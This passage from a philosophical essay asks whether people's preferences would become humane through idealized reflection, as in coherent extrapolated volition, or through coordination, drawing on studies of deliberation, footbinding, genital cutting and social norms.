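The argument also requires that kind preferences depend less on false beliefs than cruel ones do. Some people give to the poor because they expect a reward in heaven, or spare animals because they believe in reincarnation. If those beliefs are false, correcting them could make these people less kind.

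### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the fullest statement of the hopeful view. Under CEV, a powerful AI would work out what people would want under better conditions and act where those wishes agreed.

| Clause | What it means |
|---|---|
| If we "knew more" | Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so he would want box B. |
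| "Thought faster" | Someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. With another week to think, they would find and prefer a simpler way. |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | People can lose desires that they would rather not have. |
| "Had grown up farther together" | People influence one another as they develop, which may make them nicer than if they reflected alone in a padded cell. |
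| Our wishes converge | Where the future depends on decisions that humanity hasn't made yet, the AI leaves the options open. |
| Our wishes cohere | The AI acts on strong agreement, and the strength of people's wishes matters as well as their number. |
| Extrapolated and interpreted as we wish | The AI counts only the desires that people would want it to count, and the procedure can rewrite itself. |

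Fred's hatred of Steve shows how the third clause works. Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but the AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that this is a rationalisation for hatred. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years, even after he stops believing in celestial beings, so it doesn't count killing Steve as something he wants. This result depends on the morality Fred already has. If he had been raised to think that a man should kill his enemies and hoped to become better at it, the same procedure could count killing Steve as something he wants.

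Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures of how much to trust a prediction about someone's wishes. Spread is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana if they had it but would complain if they didn't have it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person now. At a short distance, the person would readily agree. At a medium distance, where Yudkowsky puts Fred's wish not to kill Steve, they would agree only after a lot of education and argument. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

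All three should weaken the case for doing something more than they weaken the case for preventing something. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop and ask for help, or shut down.

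Requiring less agreement to block the AI than to command it is a sensible precaution in case the procedure goes wrong, but it protects people better against new cruelty than against existing neglect. The ten people's better selves could fairly easily prevent a move from Equal to Sacrifice. But if the ten already lived under Sacrifice, rescuing the tenth person would take more agreement, because the AI would have to change how everyone lives.

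CEV also lets a determined minority outweigh a larger group that cares less. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference of 60%. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, argues that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because few people would gain much from it in a world with such a powerful AI. But fanatics can have strong, clear preferences too. In a note added to the account in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Cederborg's argument against bargaining from an imaginary lottery.

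### A consistent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has made no factual mistakes, has no conflicting desires and is happy to be cruel. More information would only make him better at it. Sharon Street, who thinks that a person's reasons depend on their own values, accepts that this Caligula would have reason to torture people.

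Korsgaard would reply that Caligula values his own humanity and must therefore value his victims'. Street denies that this follows. Caligula can consistently care about his own projects because they are his, just as someone can love their own children without loving everyone's. This seems right, at least if consistency means only that a person's values don't contradict each other. A more demanding idea of reason might rule out Caligula's values, but it would need moral content of its own.

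Street also stresses how different an ideally coherent Caligula would be from any human being. Real tyrants have friends, want admiration and tell themselves that their victims deserve to suffer, so arguments can appeal to things they already care about or believe. If coherent sadists are extremely rare, they make little difference to a sum of everyone's preferences. People who are cruel on principle, such as those who want hell to exist because they think eternal torment is just, may be a bigger problem. Some of them might change their minds if they stopped believing in God or free will, or if they saw what the torment was like. Others might approve of it more firmly the longer they thought about justice.

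### Choosing how to reflect

People could reflect in many ways, and these might lead to different values, but the hopeful argument treats reflection as a single process. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines meeting "galaxy Joe", a version of Carlsmith with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of tiny mirrors bouncing light around in complex patterns, which probably aren't conscious. The ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies. Galaxy Joe may have seen something precious that the ordinary Joe can't understand, or may have ended up with alien values. If a person's values are whatever comes out of the right kind of reflection, we have to know which kind is right before we can tell which Joe has the correct values.

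Ordinary influences raise the same problem. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, but regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. Afterwards, they think it showed them the truth, while someone who hasn't read it may think it brainwashed them. Whether a person ends up kind after ideal reflection could depend on whether that reflection includes reading the novel.

One could try to choose a procedure for reflection without relying on anyone's values, for example by requiring full information. But people can't resolve conflicts between their values using facts alone. One could let people reflect in whatever way they now prefer, but they may be torn about that too. Carlsmith adds that if a woman feels malice and wishes she didn't, it's unclear why the wish should automatically override the malice, since she has both desires. Asking which procedure people would choose after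 reflecting well is circular. Someone brainwashed into wanting only paperclips might sincerely say that the brainwashing helped them see the truth.

A theorist can easily get a humane answer by building decency into the procedure. Requiring ideal people to be empathetic will probably produce kinder preferences than requiring them to be tough-minded. On Railton's account, moral wrongness depends on what people would disapprove of if they considered everyone's well-being impartially. By that standard the spectators can't simply put their own fun first, but this is in large part because the standard already requires impartiality.

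We may not need to choose a single procedure for reflection. Carlsmith allows that many possible future versions of a person could agree on a lot. Few of them, for example, would want to eat as many bricks as they could. If people rejected a cruel spectacle whether they reflected alone or in company, for a week or for years, the choice of procedure wouldn't matter much, but nobody knows whether they would. People would also have to let the answer guide what they do now. Forethought gives the example of buying a birthday present for a partner. You might suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection you would give strangers' interests as much weight as your partner's, and still buy the present.

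### Would people come to agree?

People with very different outlooks agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. This could mean that people's deeper values are already similar.

Forethought thinks people's current agreement is weak evidence that they would agree after reflection. Health and wealth help with almost any goal, so people can agree on them and still ultimately want different things. People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon church had defended polygamy, but under intense pressure from the US government its president announced in 1890 that he had received a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. And people have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views may move further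 apart as they do more.

Over the last few centuries, many societies have abolished slavery and extended rights to women, which might suggest that people drift toward better values as they learn more. Forethought replies that people raised with modern values will naturally see a trend toward those values as progress. The trend may also have depended on luck, such as who won the Second World War, or on economic conditions that won't last. Some of it came from oppressed groups protesting and organising, which farmed animals can't do. Factory farming didn't exist in 1900, and by 2025 it was killing more than 70 billion land animals a year.

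These replies show that agreement isn't guaranteed, but the abolition of slavery seems to be some evidence for the hopeful argument. Defenders of slavery relied on false claims about the abilities and contentment of enslaved people. Correcting those claims weakened the case for slavery, whatever else helped to end it.

Forethought's main argument is about what it calls free parameters, the many choices that consistency and factual knowledge leave open. On a subjectivist view, what is good for the world to contain depends on what each person would prefer after reflecting in their own way. Two people could both conclude that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. They could also disagree about how much to trust intuitions compared with simple theories, or how far to let reflection take them from their present values. Forethought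 sees no reason why people with different starting intuitions should make all these choices the same way.

Forethought is asking whether everyone would agree on the best possible future, and this is a strong argument against expecting that. A humane outcome requires less agreement. People who disagree about the best kind of pleasure can still agree that nobody should live in agony to amuse an audience.

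*CEV*, a short essay, argues that people may agree less the more we ask about their ideal worlds. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian may all behave much alike toward their neighbours, and any of them could be polite or rude. Their ideologies matter more when they vote or give to charity, and most when they imagine redesigning the universe. In almost every case, one person's paradise would be hell for the others. The essay therefore suggests combining people's wishes first and extrapolating afterwards. One reply to the essay was that people who could accurately foresee daily life in their paradise might react to it as they would to a real place, with the ordinary decency they show their neighbours.

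### Agreeing in the abstract

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, hypothesizes that values converge when people state them abstractly enough. Someone who loves pizza and hates seafood may disagree about dinner with someone who has the opposite tastes, but both want people to be able to eat food they like. Abstract descriptions leave out details, so many conflicting preferences become the same one. At the most abstract level, nearly everyone might want something like human flourishing, though Ruthenis accepts that true sadists are an exception.

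A reader replied that the details matter when someone has to act. If we describe the world only as "good" or "bad", everyone agrees that it should be good, but they may disagree completely about which situations count as good. Ruthenis answered that people can still be happy enough with any outcome that fits the shared description. Suppose Ann ranks three outcomes a, b, c and Bob ranks them c, b, a, while both think three other outcomes are much worse. They can agree to choose among a, b and c, and b is an obvious compromise.

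That works for pizza, because the pizza lover can be content while others eat fish. It works less well for the spectacle. The spectators and the victim might all endorse "everyone should get what they deserve", but the spectators may think the victim deserves the ordeal. Almost everyone can support a slogan like "treat everyone decently" because they can still disagree about what decency requires.

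### When ideal advisers disagree

If people still disagree after reflection, we have to combine their improved preferences, just as we did the original ones. Adler studies this problem for theories in which moral facts depend on the preferences of a group of ideal advisers, who are rational, well informed and impartial.

Michael Smith argued that such advisers can't disagree, because a rational person's desires must have a justification that other people could also accept. Adler replies that two people can know all the same facts and still justify their preferences by different values. For example, Sarah may favour higher taxes to increase equality, even if this greatly reduces total well-being, because equality fits her deepest values and those her parents taught her. Her explanation is coherent, and she isn't favouring herself. Smith could say that a truly rational person needs reasons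 that don't refer to their own upbringing, but the ordinary idea of rationality doesn't clearly require this.

Adler then assumes that the advisers could have any combination of rankings. The moral ranking must respect their agreement, treat them equally, and compare each pair of options using only their views about that pair. With more than two options, only the Unanimity Rule meets these conditions. Under this rule, one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser ranks it at least as high. The rule avoids the impossibility in Arrow's theorem by leaving some pairs of options unranked. If one adviser thinks x is better than y and another thinks the reverse, neither option is better and they aren't equally good.

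Suppose nine of ten ideal advisers think Equal is better than Sacrifice, but one adds up people's welfare and prefers Sacrifice. The Unanimity Rule then won't rank Equal above Sacrifice, so a single dissenter is enough to block a collective judgment against how Sacrifice treats the tenth person.

Adler points out that the advisers won't disagree about everything. It's hard to believe that any ideal adviser would rather have 100,000 babies tortured than ten, or ten rather than none. It's much easier to imagine them disagreeing about whether physical injury, lost liberty or emotional suffering is worst. The rule could therefore imply that gratuitous torture is wrong without settling many hard choices. Even the result about torture depends on keeping Caligula out of the group. The requirement of impartiality excludes him if he only wants to enjoy himself, but it may not exclude someone who impartially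 believes that everyone ought to suffer.

If the advisers' possible disagreements are narrow enough, other rules become available, including majority vote. But Adler shows that these rules become unavailable again if the same pattern of rankings must always give the same result and advisers could disagree without limit in enough other situations. An alternative is to consider how strongly each adviser prefers one option to another, as CEV does with people's wishes. Nine advisers who felt strongly could then outweigh one who was nearly indifferent. But this requires comparing how strongly different people feel, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle how to do that. Reflection may leave fewer disagreements, but a rule is still needed to settle those that remain.

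### People who have learned to want little

People can want too little for themselves, as well as cruel things for others. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster analysed preferences that adapt to what is possible, like those of the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. The fox doesn't choose to change its preference, so it's odd to treat that preference as a reason for leaving the grapes out of reach.

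Sen, who described how people in long deprivation limit their desires, also cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, who were generally a very deprived group. A government that ranked people's needs by their complaints would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

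Better information can sometimes undo the adaptation. Martha Nussbaum describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme reached their village, they apparently didn't consider themselves malnourished or their conditions unhealthy. Afterwards, they asked the local authorities for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. This fits the hopeful argument well, because the women had lacked knowledge about their own health and what was possible.

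Information may not be enough when hardship has shaped a person's values too. A woman may know exactly how much more her brothers eat and still believe that a good sister should eat less. If her reflection starts from that belief, she may endorse her own hunger. Nussbaum therefore supplements informed preferences with a list of capabilities she thinks every society should guarantee its members, such as bodily health and control over their own environment. The list would protect the woman, but it comes largely from moral argument rather than from her preferences.

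Treating oppressed people's preferences as faulty is also risky. Serene Khader warns that people who seem to accept their deprivation may be making the best of a bad situation. The woman may eat less because she needs her brothers' support, and would eat more if she had an income. Giving her an income would respect her preference, whereas overruling her might leave her without that support. Yudkowsky similarly argues that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be carrying out Fred's deeper wishes.

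A good test of an adapted preference is therefore to change the person's options and see what they choose. If someone could safely eat as much as her brothers and still chose to eat less, we would have much better evidence of what she wants. But when we combine people's preferences, we usually have to decide whose options to improve before anyone can run that test.

### What happens when people do think it over

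Researchers have studied the effects of a small amount of reflection, although nobody can observe ideal reflection. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer published an experiment in 2020 with 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Half the students studied the ethics of eating meat, and the other half, the control group, studied charitable giving. Each group read a philosophical article, could watch a related video and took part in a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group.

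The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were mostly meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the control group.

A follow-up study had similar results. In it, 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism. Beforehand, 37% agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, and a few days afterwards 54% did. Receipts for 113 of them showed that the share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51% to 42%, while it didn't change in a comparison group. Half the students had also watched a film with footage from factory farms, but the film made no detectable difference to their opinions.

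These effects are striking for one reading and one discussion, although the students still made most of their usual meat purchases. The receipts show that the students weren't only saying what their teachers wanted to hear. But the reading in the follow-up argued for one side, so we can't separate the effect of thinking about meat from the effect of hearing a case against it. A clever defence of eating meat might have moved students the other way.

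People who reflect on ethics for a living show an even wider gap between judgement and behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed American professors and found that 60% of ethicists thought regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, a share not detectably lower than in the other groups. Combining the ethicists' considered judgements would therefore produce values much kinder to animals than combining their food choices would.

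Deliberative polls test whether reflection changes people's views on public policy. A random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in moderated groups, question experts and answer the survey again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method. In a 2007 poll in Bulgaria with about 255 participants, the share who thought that Roma people should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43% to 21%.

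A larger poll, America in One Room, brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend in 2019. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return to their home countries before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for "baby bonds", a proposal to give children publicly funded savings, fell from about 62% to 21%. The Democrats may have doubted that the bonds would work or were worth the cost, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean they became less kind, but it does show that deliberation doesn't make every generous policy more popular. In a 2023 poll of nearly 600 voters about democratic reform, Republican support for letting people with felony convictions vote after leaving prison rose from 35% to 58%.

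Discussion without these safeguards can push groups further apart. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie had about 60 people from two Colorado cities, one liberal and one conservative, discuss climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions with others from their own city. Most groups became more extreme. On civil unions, the liberal groups became more favourable and the conservative groups less favourable. People who had "grown up farther together" in one of these cities might have moved further from the views of people in the other.

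The deliberative polls suggest that people often become less harsh toward a minority when they hear balanced arguments in mixed company. They don't show how much further the change would go with more time. A weekend of discussion is closer to Forethought's ten metres than to its hundred miles. The organisers also had to choose the briefing materials, experts and mix of people in each room.

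## Coordination that ends practices few people want

Many of the ethicists who thought it wrong to eat mammals ate them anyway, but any one of them could have stopped alone. Some customs are harder to leave because anyone who gives them up alone ends up much worse off. Every family may then continue a practice they would all be glad to end. People can end such a custom without changing their values, as long as they can give it up together.

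### Two customs, one better for everybody

Footbinding in China is the best-known example. When a girl was about six to eight, her parents bent her four smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it tightly, to produce a foot about four inches long. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie, 1996) cites an estimate that perhaps 10% of girls did not survive this. Parents usually said that a daughter needed bound feet to make a proper marriage.

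*Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm* (Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, 2015) gives a simple model of how such a custom can last. The paper applies it to genital cutting, but it works for footbinding too. Families that bind their daughters' feet want wives with bound feet for their sons, and families that don't bind want wives with natural feet. Families meet at random, and a marriage succeeds only if both follow the same custom. Suppose each family gains 10 from a marriage, and a family that binds loses 4, including the daughter's pain.

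| | Second family binds | Second family doesn't bind |
|---|---|---|
| First family binds | 6 each | First gets −4, second gets 0 |
| First family doesn't bind | First gets 0, second gets −4 | 10 each |

If all the other families bind their daughters' feet, a family gets 6 by binding and 0 by refusing, so it binds. If no other family binds, it gets 10 by not binding and −4 by binding, so it doesn't bind. Both customs are therefore stable, although every family would prefer the one without binding.

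Any rule that satisfies the Pareto principle ranks natural feet above bound feet here. The families' combined preferences are already humane, and the cruelty comes from each family having to act alone.

In this model, a family does better by not binding once more than 30% of the others have stopped. At exactly 30%, both choices are worth 3 on average, half of what each family had when everyone bound. The first families to stop therefore lose a lot if they leave their children's marriages to chance. They can avoid most of the loss by first finding each other and agreeing that their children will marry within the group.

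### How footbinding ended

Mackie argues that reformers in China did this. The Manchu rulers had failed to abolish footbinding in 1665, despite threatening harsh penalties, and failed again in 1847. In 1874 missionaries founded a society for their converts, with a pledge modelled on the one that American campaigners against alcohol used. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second promise meant that members' daughters could find husbands among other members' sons.

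Other reformers copied the pledge, and a Chinese society founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. Each new family widened the choice of marriage partners, so members had a reason to recruit. Once the group was large enough, they also had little reason to break the pledge, whereas someone who promises to pay for a shared cause can still gain by letting others pay. The societies told people that footbinding was harmful and that the rest of the world didn't do it. Mackie argues that this reduced the number of families needed to turn the whole marriage market away from footbinding.

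Footbinding was a custom about a thousand years old. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, its rate fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

The anthropologist Hill Gates doubted that the pledges did much to end footbinding. Hardly anyone in Gates's survey remembered hearing the campaigners' message. Gates argued that footbinding declined because cheap factory goods displaced the cloth and other things that girls with bound feet could make at home. Mackie replied that the campaign and the example of the elite could have reached villages indirectly.

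The speed of the change doesn't settle this dispute, because factories could also have set off a rapid shift in a marriage market. If lost earnings raise the cost of binding from 4 to 6 in the model, only 20% of families have to stop before the rest follow. Mackie may therefore be right that footbinding was a convention but overestimate how much the pledges did to end it.

### Genital cutting

Mackie hoped that pledges could also end female genital cutting, which causes severe pain, infections and dangerous births. A 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students suggested that families were trapped in a similar way. Among the students, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish cutting, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their own daughters. In 1998 Mackie learned that villagers in Malicounda, Senegal, had created their own pledge without knowing about the 1996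 article, and that nearby villages were following them. Development agencies have since spent millions of dollars a year on programmes based on Mackie's theory, many of which lead up to families publicly promising to stop.

Efferson, Vogt and colleagues tested the theory in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. If families were coordinating, nearly all or nearly none in each community should cut their daughters. Parents might not answer honestly about cutting, so the researchers looked for henna, which families in Gezira put on a young girl's feet only when they have her cut. They photographed the feet of girls starting primary school, and doctors asked the girls about cutting during a routine medical exam. The study covered about 2,300 girls.

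One community had a rate of 100%. The rest were spread between the extremes, with no gap between communities that cut and communities that didn't. A single community might contain two marriage markets with opposite customs, so the researchers also tested how readily 2,260 adults associated pictures of cut and uncut girls with positive or negative words. Two customs should have produced two clusters of attitudes, but the scores formed only one. Efferson and colleagues conclude that families who cut often live next door to families who don't. They don't claim that marriage is irrelevant, since some people in every community said their family would refuse a match because of the other family's practice.

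One explanation is that families differ in how many others must stop cutting before they will. Novak (2017), in *Persistent norms and tipping points*, used data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso to argue that such differences can keep a community's cutting rate stable between zero and universal. Suppose four of ten families will stop as soon as one family has, and the other six will stop only after seven have. Once one of the four pledges to stop, the other three follow, but the remaining six keep cutting. In a University of Zurich news release, Sonja Vogt similarly warned that public declarations may only bring together families who were already inclined to stop.

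A later study in Ethiopia also found little sign of a convention. Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025), in *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, surveyed 5,163 adults in nine neighbouring zones. Only 6.3% said they would want cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, and the figure ranged from 1.4% to 12.1% across the zones. People were more likely to favour cutting if they chatted with, respected or could borrow money from someone who favoured it, so neighbours probably influence each other. Cutting is illegal in Ethiopia, and indirect questions in 2016 had put support at 22%, so some people surely hid their views. Myers and colleagues point out that nobody has specified how quickly a convention should collapse, so these communities could be in the last stages of such a collapse.

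The marriage explanation fits some places better than others. In the Afar and Amhara regions of Ethiopia, 55.1% of participants in *Prevalence and Barriers to Ending Female Genital Cutting* (2020) believed that a girl must be cut to marry. Somali women interviewed for *I just wanted to be like everyone else…* (2025) also described marriage as a strong motive. But most people in the Senegambian communities covered by *The role of older women in contesting norms* (2018) firmly denied that cutting was necessary for marriage or led to a better one. That study attributes the practice to a convention among peers. The version of the theory in which all families are alike and care mainly about marriage looks wrong as a general account, though families do seem to affect each other's choices.

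Families can also coordinate on something that is only slightly less cruel. *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a milder practice helps people abandon a harmful one or becomes the new norm. Duarte's summary of the results reports that a less invasive form of cutting has largely replaced the most severe form in Somalia. The researchers found no robust evidence that this was leading families to stop cutting altogether. Girls suffer less, but the milder form is likely to persist unless something else changes, such as the penalties families face for not cutting.

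Where families have private reasons for cutting, changing their attitudes may work better than organising a pledge. In two experiments, Vogt, Mohmmed Zaid and colleagues (2016) showed people in Sudan films that dramatised local disagreements about cutting. The films improved attitudes toward uncut girls, and one had a fairly lasting effect. The experiments included nearly 8,000 participants in 127 communities, according to the science news service idw.

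### Mistaken beliefs about what others think

The families in the payoff table might all know that every family dislikes footbinding and still be unable to stop. In other cases, most people privately oppose a practice but keep it up because they wrongly believe that most others support it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. In 1968, for example, most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people supported racial segregation.

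The same could happen in the ten-person case, where Equal wins if five of the nine better-off people care enough about the tenth. All five might choose Sacrifice in an open vote if each thinks the other eight would despise them for choosing Equal. Equal would win once they learned what the others thought, even though nobody's values had changed.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) tested this idea in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives work. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh and put them in groups of about 30 from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men also guessed how many others in their group had agreed, with a prize for the best guess, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

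The researchers then showed a random half of the men the true figure for their group. Each man chose between a $5 gift card and a service that would help his wife find a job. Among those who hadn't seen the figure, 23% chose the service. Seeing the figure raised the share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, the researchers phoned the men to ask what their wives had done.

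| Outcome | Without the true figure | Increase from seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Husband chose the job service | 23% | 9 points |
| Wife had applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 10 points |
| Wife had interviewed for a job outside the home | 1% | 5 points |

More of these wives were also working outside the home, but the difference was too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. The later results rely on husbands' reports and leave out about a quarter of the original men.

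In a second experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between making calls from home and interviewing people in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told some of them that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. This raised the share who chose the malls from 18% to 33%, and the share who turned up to work there from 15% to 26%.

The men may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. To check, the researchers gave half the men in the national survey a list of opinions and asked only how many they agreed with, so nobody had to reveal a view on women's work. Estimated support was 80%, almost the same as with the direct question.

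These are large effects for one piece of information, but most men who saw the true figure still took the gift card. Thinking that women should be allowed to work is different from wanting one's own wife to. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimation among students in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns on questions about how women's work affects the family. So mistaken beliefs probably explain only part of why so few wives worked outside the home.

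Correcting beliefs also helps only if people are kinder than their neighbours think. In the Ethiopian survey, only 3.1% of those who favoured cutting thought others would approve of it, so telling them the truth would change little. If people underestimate how common a cruel practice is, learning the truth could even encourage them to take part. *Theory and practice of social norms interventions* (2018) warns that campaigns can reinforce a harmful practice by announcing how many people follow it.

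### Coordination can also support cruelty

The pressures that can end a cruel custom can also spread one. According to Mackie, footbinding began at the imperial court and moved down through society as families competed to marry their daughters into higher-status families. The most severe form of genital cutting reached the Sudanese town of Nyertete in a similar way and became universal there within about 20 years.

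Punishment makes the problem more general. In 1992 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published a model in which people copy whichever strategies do best. People who follow the strategies Boyd and Richerson called moralistic punish anyone who breaks a rule and anyone who fails to punish a rule-breaker. Once these strategies are common, they can keep almost any behaviour going, including behaviour that benefits nobody.

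Suppose each of ten people loses 4 points by performing a pointless ritual. If anyone refuses, the other nine each punish them, which takes 1 point from the refuser and 0.5 from each punisher. Refusing saves 4 points but loses 9. Someone who performs the ritual but won't punish a refuser saves 0.5 points, then loses 8 when the other eight punish them for it. Everyone therefore performs the ritual. Since nobody refuses, people almost never have to punish anyone, so they lose little by maintaining the threat.

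The model would work the same way whether the ritual were charity or persecution. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* (2022) gives blood feuds, corruption and protection rackets as examples of harmful behaviour that norms can support. But the model explains only how a norm survives once it is common, so it doesn't imply that cruel norms are as likely to arise as kind ones. Competition between groups could eliminate norms that weaken a group, but persecuting a small minority may not weaken the group much.

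Experiments have found people enforcing harmful norms even when the stakes are low. In one that Klaus Abbink and colleagues reported in 2017, members of a group could put money into a joint project that lost money for both the contributor and the group. People contributed more when they could punish each other, which left the group poorer. Most participants in a follow-up thought that contributing nothing was socially inappropriate, even though it was best for everyone. They may have carried over the usually sensible rule that decent people contribute to joint projects.

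People also enforce norms they don't believe in. In experiments that Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy published in 2009, participants gave in to social pressure when rating wines or an academic text, then publicly criticised the one person who had disagreed with the group. The researchers argue that people do this to make their own conformity look sincere. If so, a few frightened conformists could persuade everyone else that a cruel norm has real support.

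### Did people's values change instead?

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell put more weight on changes in morality itself in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). *The Concept of Moral Progress* (Albersmeier 2022) notes that their examples of progress include better moral concepts and a better understanding of virtues. Buchanan and Powell are especially interested in how people come to care about those outside their own group. They argue that people tend to do this when life is safe, and become more hostile to outsiders when they face disease, scarcity or attack.

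Coordination can't explain some changes, such as the end of slavery. Slaveholders profited from slavery, so an agreement that served all of them would have kept it. Ending it required other people to value enslaved people's freedom, or enslaved people to gain enough power to win it themselves.

Footbinding is a more mixed case, because the campaigners changed people's opinions about bound feet, but parents had wanted their daughters to do well all along. Mackie made a similar point to UC San Diego about parents who have their daughters cut, saying "they will stop because they love them". The example of the Somali students suggests that opinion can turn against a practice well before behaviour changes. Changes in belief may therefore make people want to stop, and coordination may then let them do so.

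In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer allows for both processes. He counts getting rid of bad norms as one type of moral progress, alongside greater wellbeing, equality and concern for others. The causes he describes include new moral insights, social movements, technology and the growth of societies. He thinks progress happens in institutions "rather than individual minds", because institutions store what earlier generations learned. That could explain why a society keeps a humane custom after people have forgotten why it began.

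Sauer also argues that social change tends toward moral improvement. If punishment can support almost any norm, coordination alone gives no reason to expect improvement. Improvement also requires that people be more willing to leave cruel customs than kind ones. With footbinding, the parents who chose the custom also cared about the girls who suffered from it. That safeguard is missing when the people who suffer are strangers or enemies.

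### When coordination leads to better treatment

Coordination is therefore most likely to help when the people who keep a practice going already care about its victims, or would benefit from ending it for other reasons. This was true of parents in China. But if all nine better-off people want the extra points they get from Sacrifice, helping them coordinate would only make it more secure.

People who want to stop also have to find each other and trust each other's promises. Bound feet are easy to see, so a family could tell whether others were keeping the pledge. Genital cutting is hidden, and Mackie thinks this makes public pledges more important, because families can't otherwise tell whether their neighbours have changed.

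Enough people must also be willing to abandon the practice for the rest to follow, and they need a humane alternative. If the most reluctant families have strong private reasons to continue, a pledge may protect only the daughters of those who join it. If a milder but still cruel practice is available, families may settle for that. Even then, a pledge can help some children immediately, because the families who join don't have to wait for everyone else to agree.

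## Coordination to pay for shared moral aims

Many people want something to exist for moral reasons, such as help for the poor or better lives for farm animals, but don't want it enough to pay for it alone. This is called a moral public good. Unlike a street lamp, which helps everyone who walks past it, a moral public good may bring no personal benefit to the people who pay for it. They are equally pleased whoever pays, so people who promise money can still gain by leaving the cost to others. This makes funding harder to organise than a pledge against footbinding.

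*Capitalism and Freedom* (Friedman, 1962) uses this point to defend public poverty relief, although Friedman was a leading advocate of free markets. He was distressed by poverty and glad to see it relieved, whoever paid. He thought people might all be willing to give "provided everyone else did", but might give less without that assurance. Public pressure can provide it in a small community, but much less easily in a large, impersonal society. Friedman therefore accepted that government should guarantee everyone a minimum standard of living, and he saw no way to set that minimum except by how much most people were willing to tax themselves.

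### How a joint rule multiplies each contribution

Suppose each of n people values a dollar spent on their own projects at p, and a dollar that anyone spends on a shared aim at s. If p is larger than s, a person deciding alone keeps the dollar, because giving it away costs p and gains only s. But if a rule makes everyone give a dollar, each person loses p and gains n times s. They all prefer the rule if

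ns > p, or n > p/s.

If people care 50 times as much about a dollar for themselves as about a dollar for a shared moral aim, any 51 of them would gain if they each paid a dollar toward it. In general, everyone gains when the number of contributors exceeds the ratio of private to shared value.

Suppose the ten people already live under Sacrifice. Moving to Equal takes 10 points from each of the nine and gives the tenth person 69, so the tenth person gains about 0.77 points for each point given up. Someone acting alone would give up points only if they cared at least 1.3 times as much about the tenth person's points as about their own. If all nine have to give together, each gives up 10 points and the tenth person gains 69. They would all vote for Equal if they cared just over a seventh as much about the tenth person's points as about their own.

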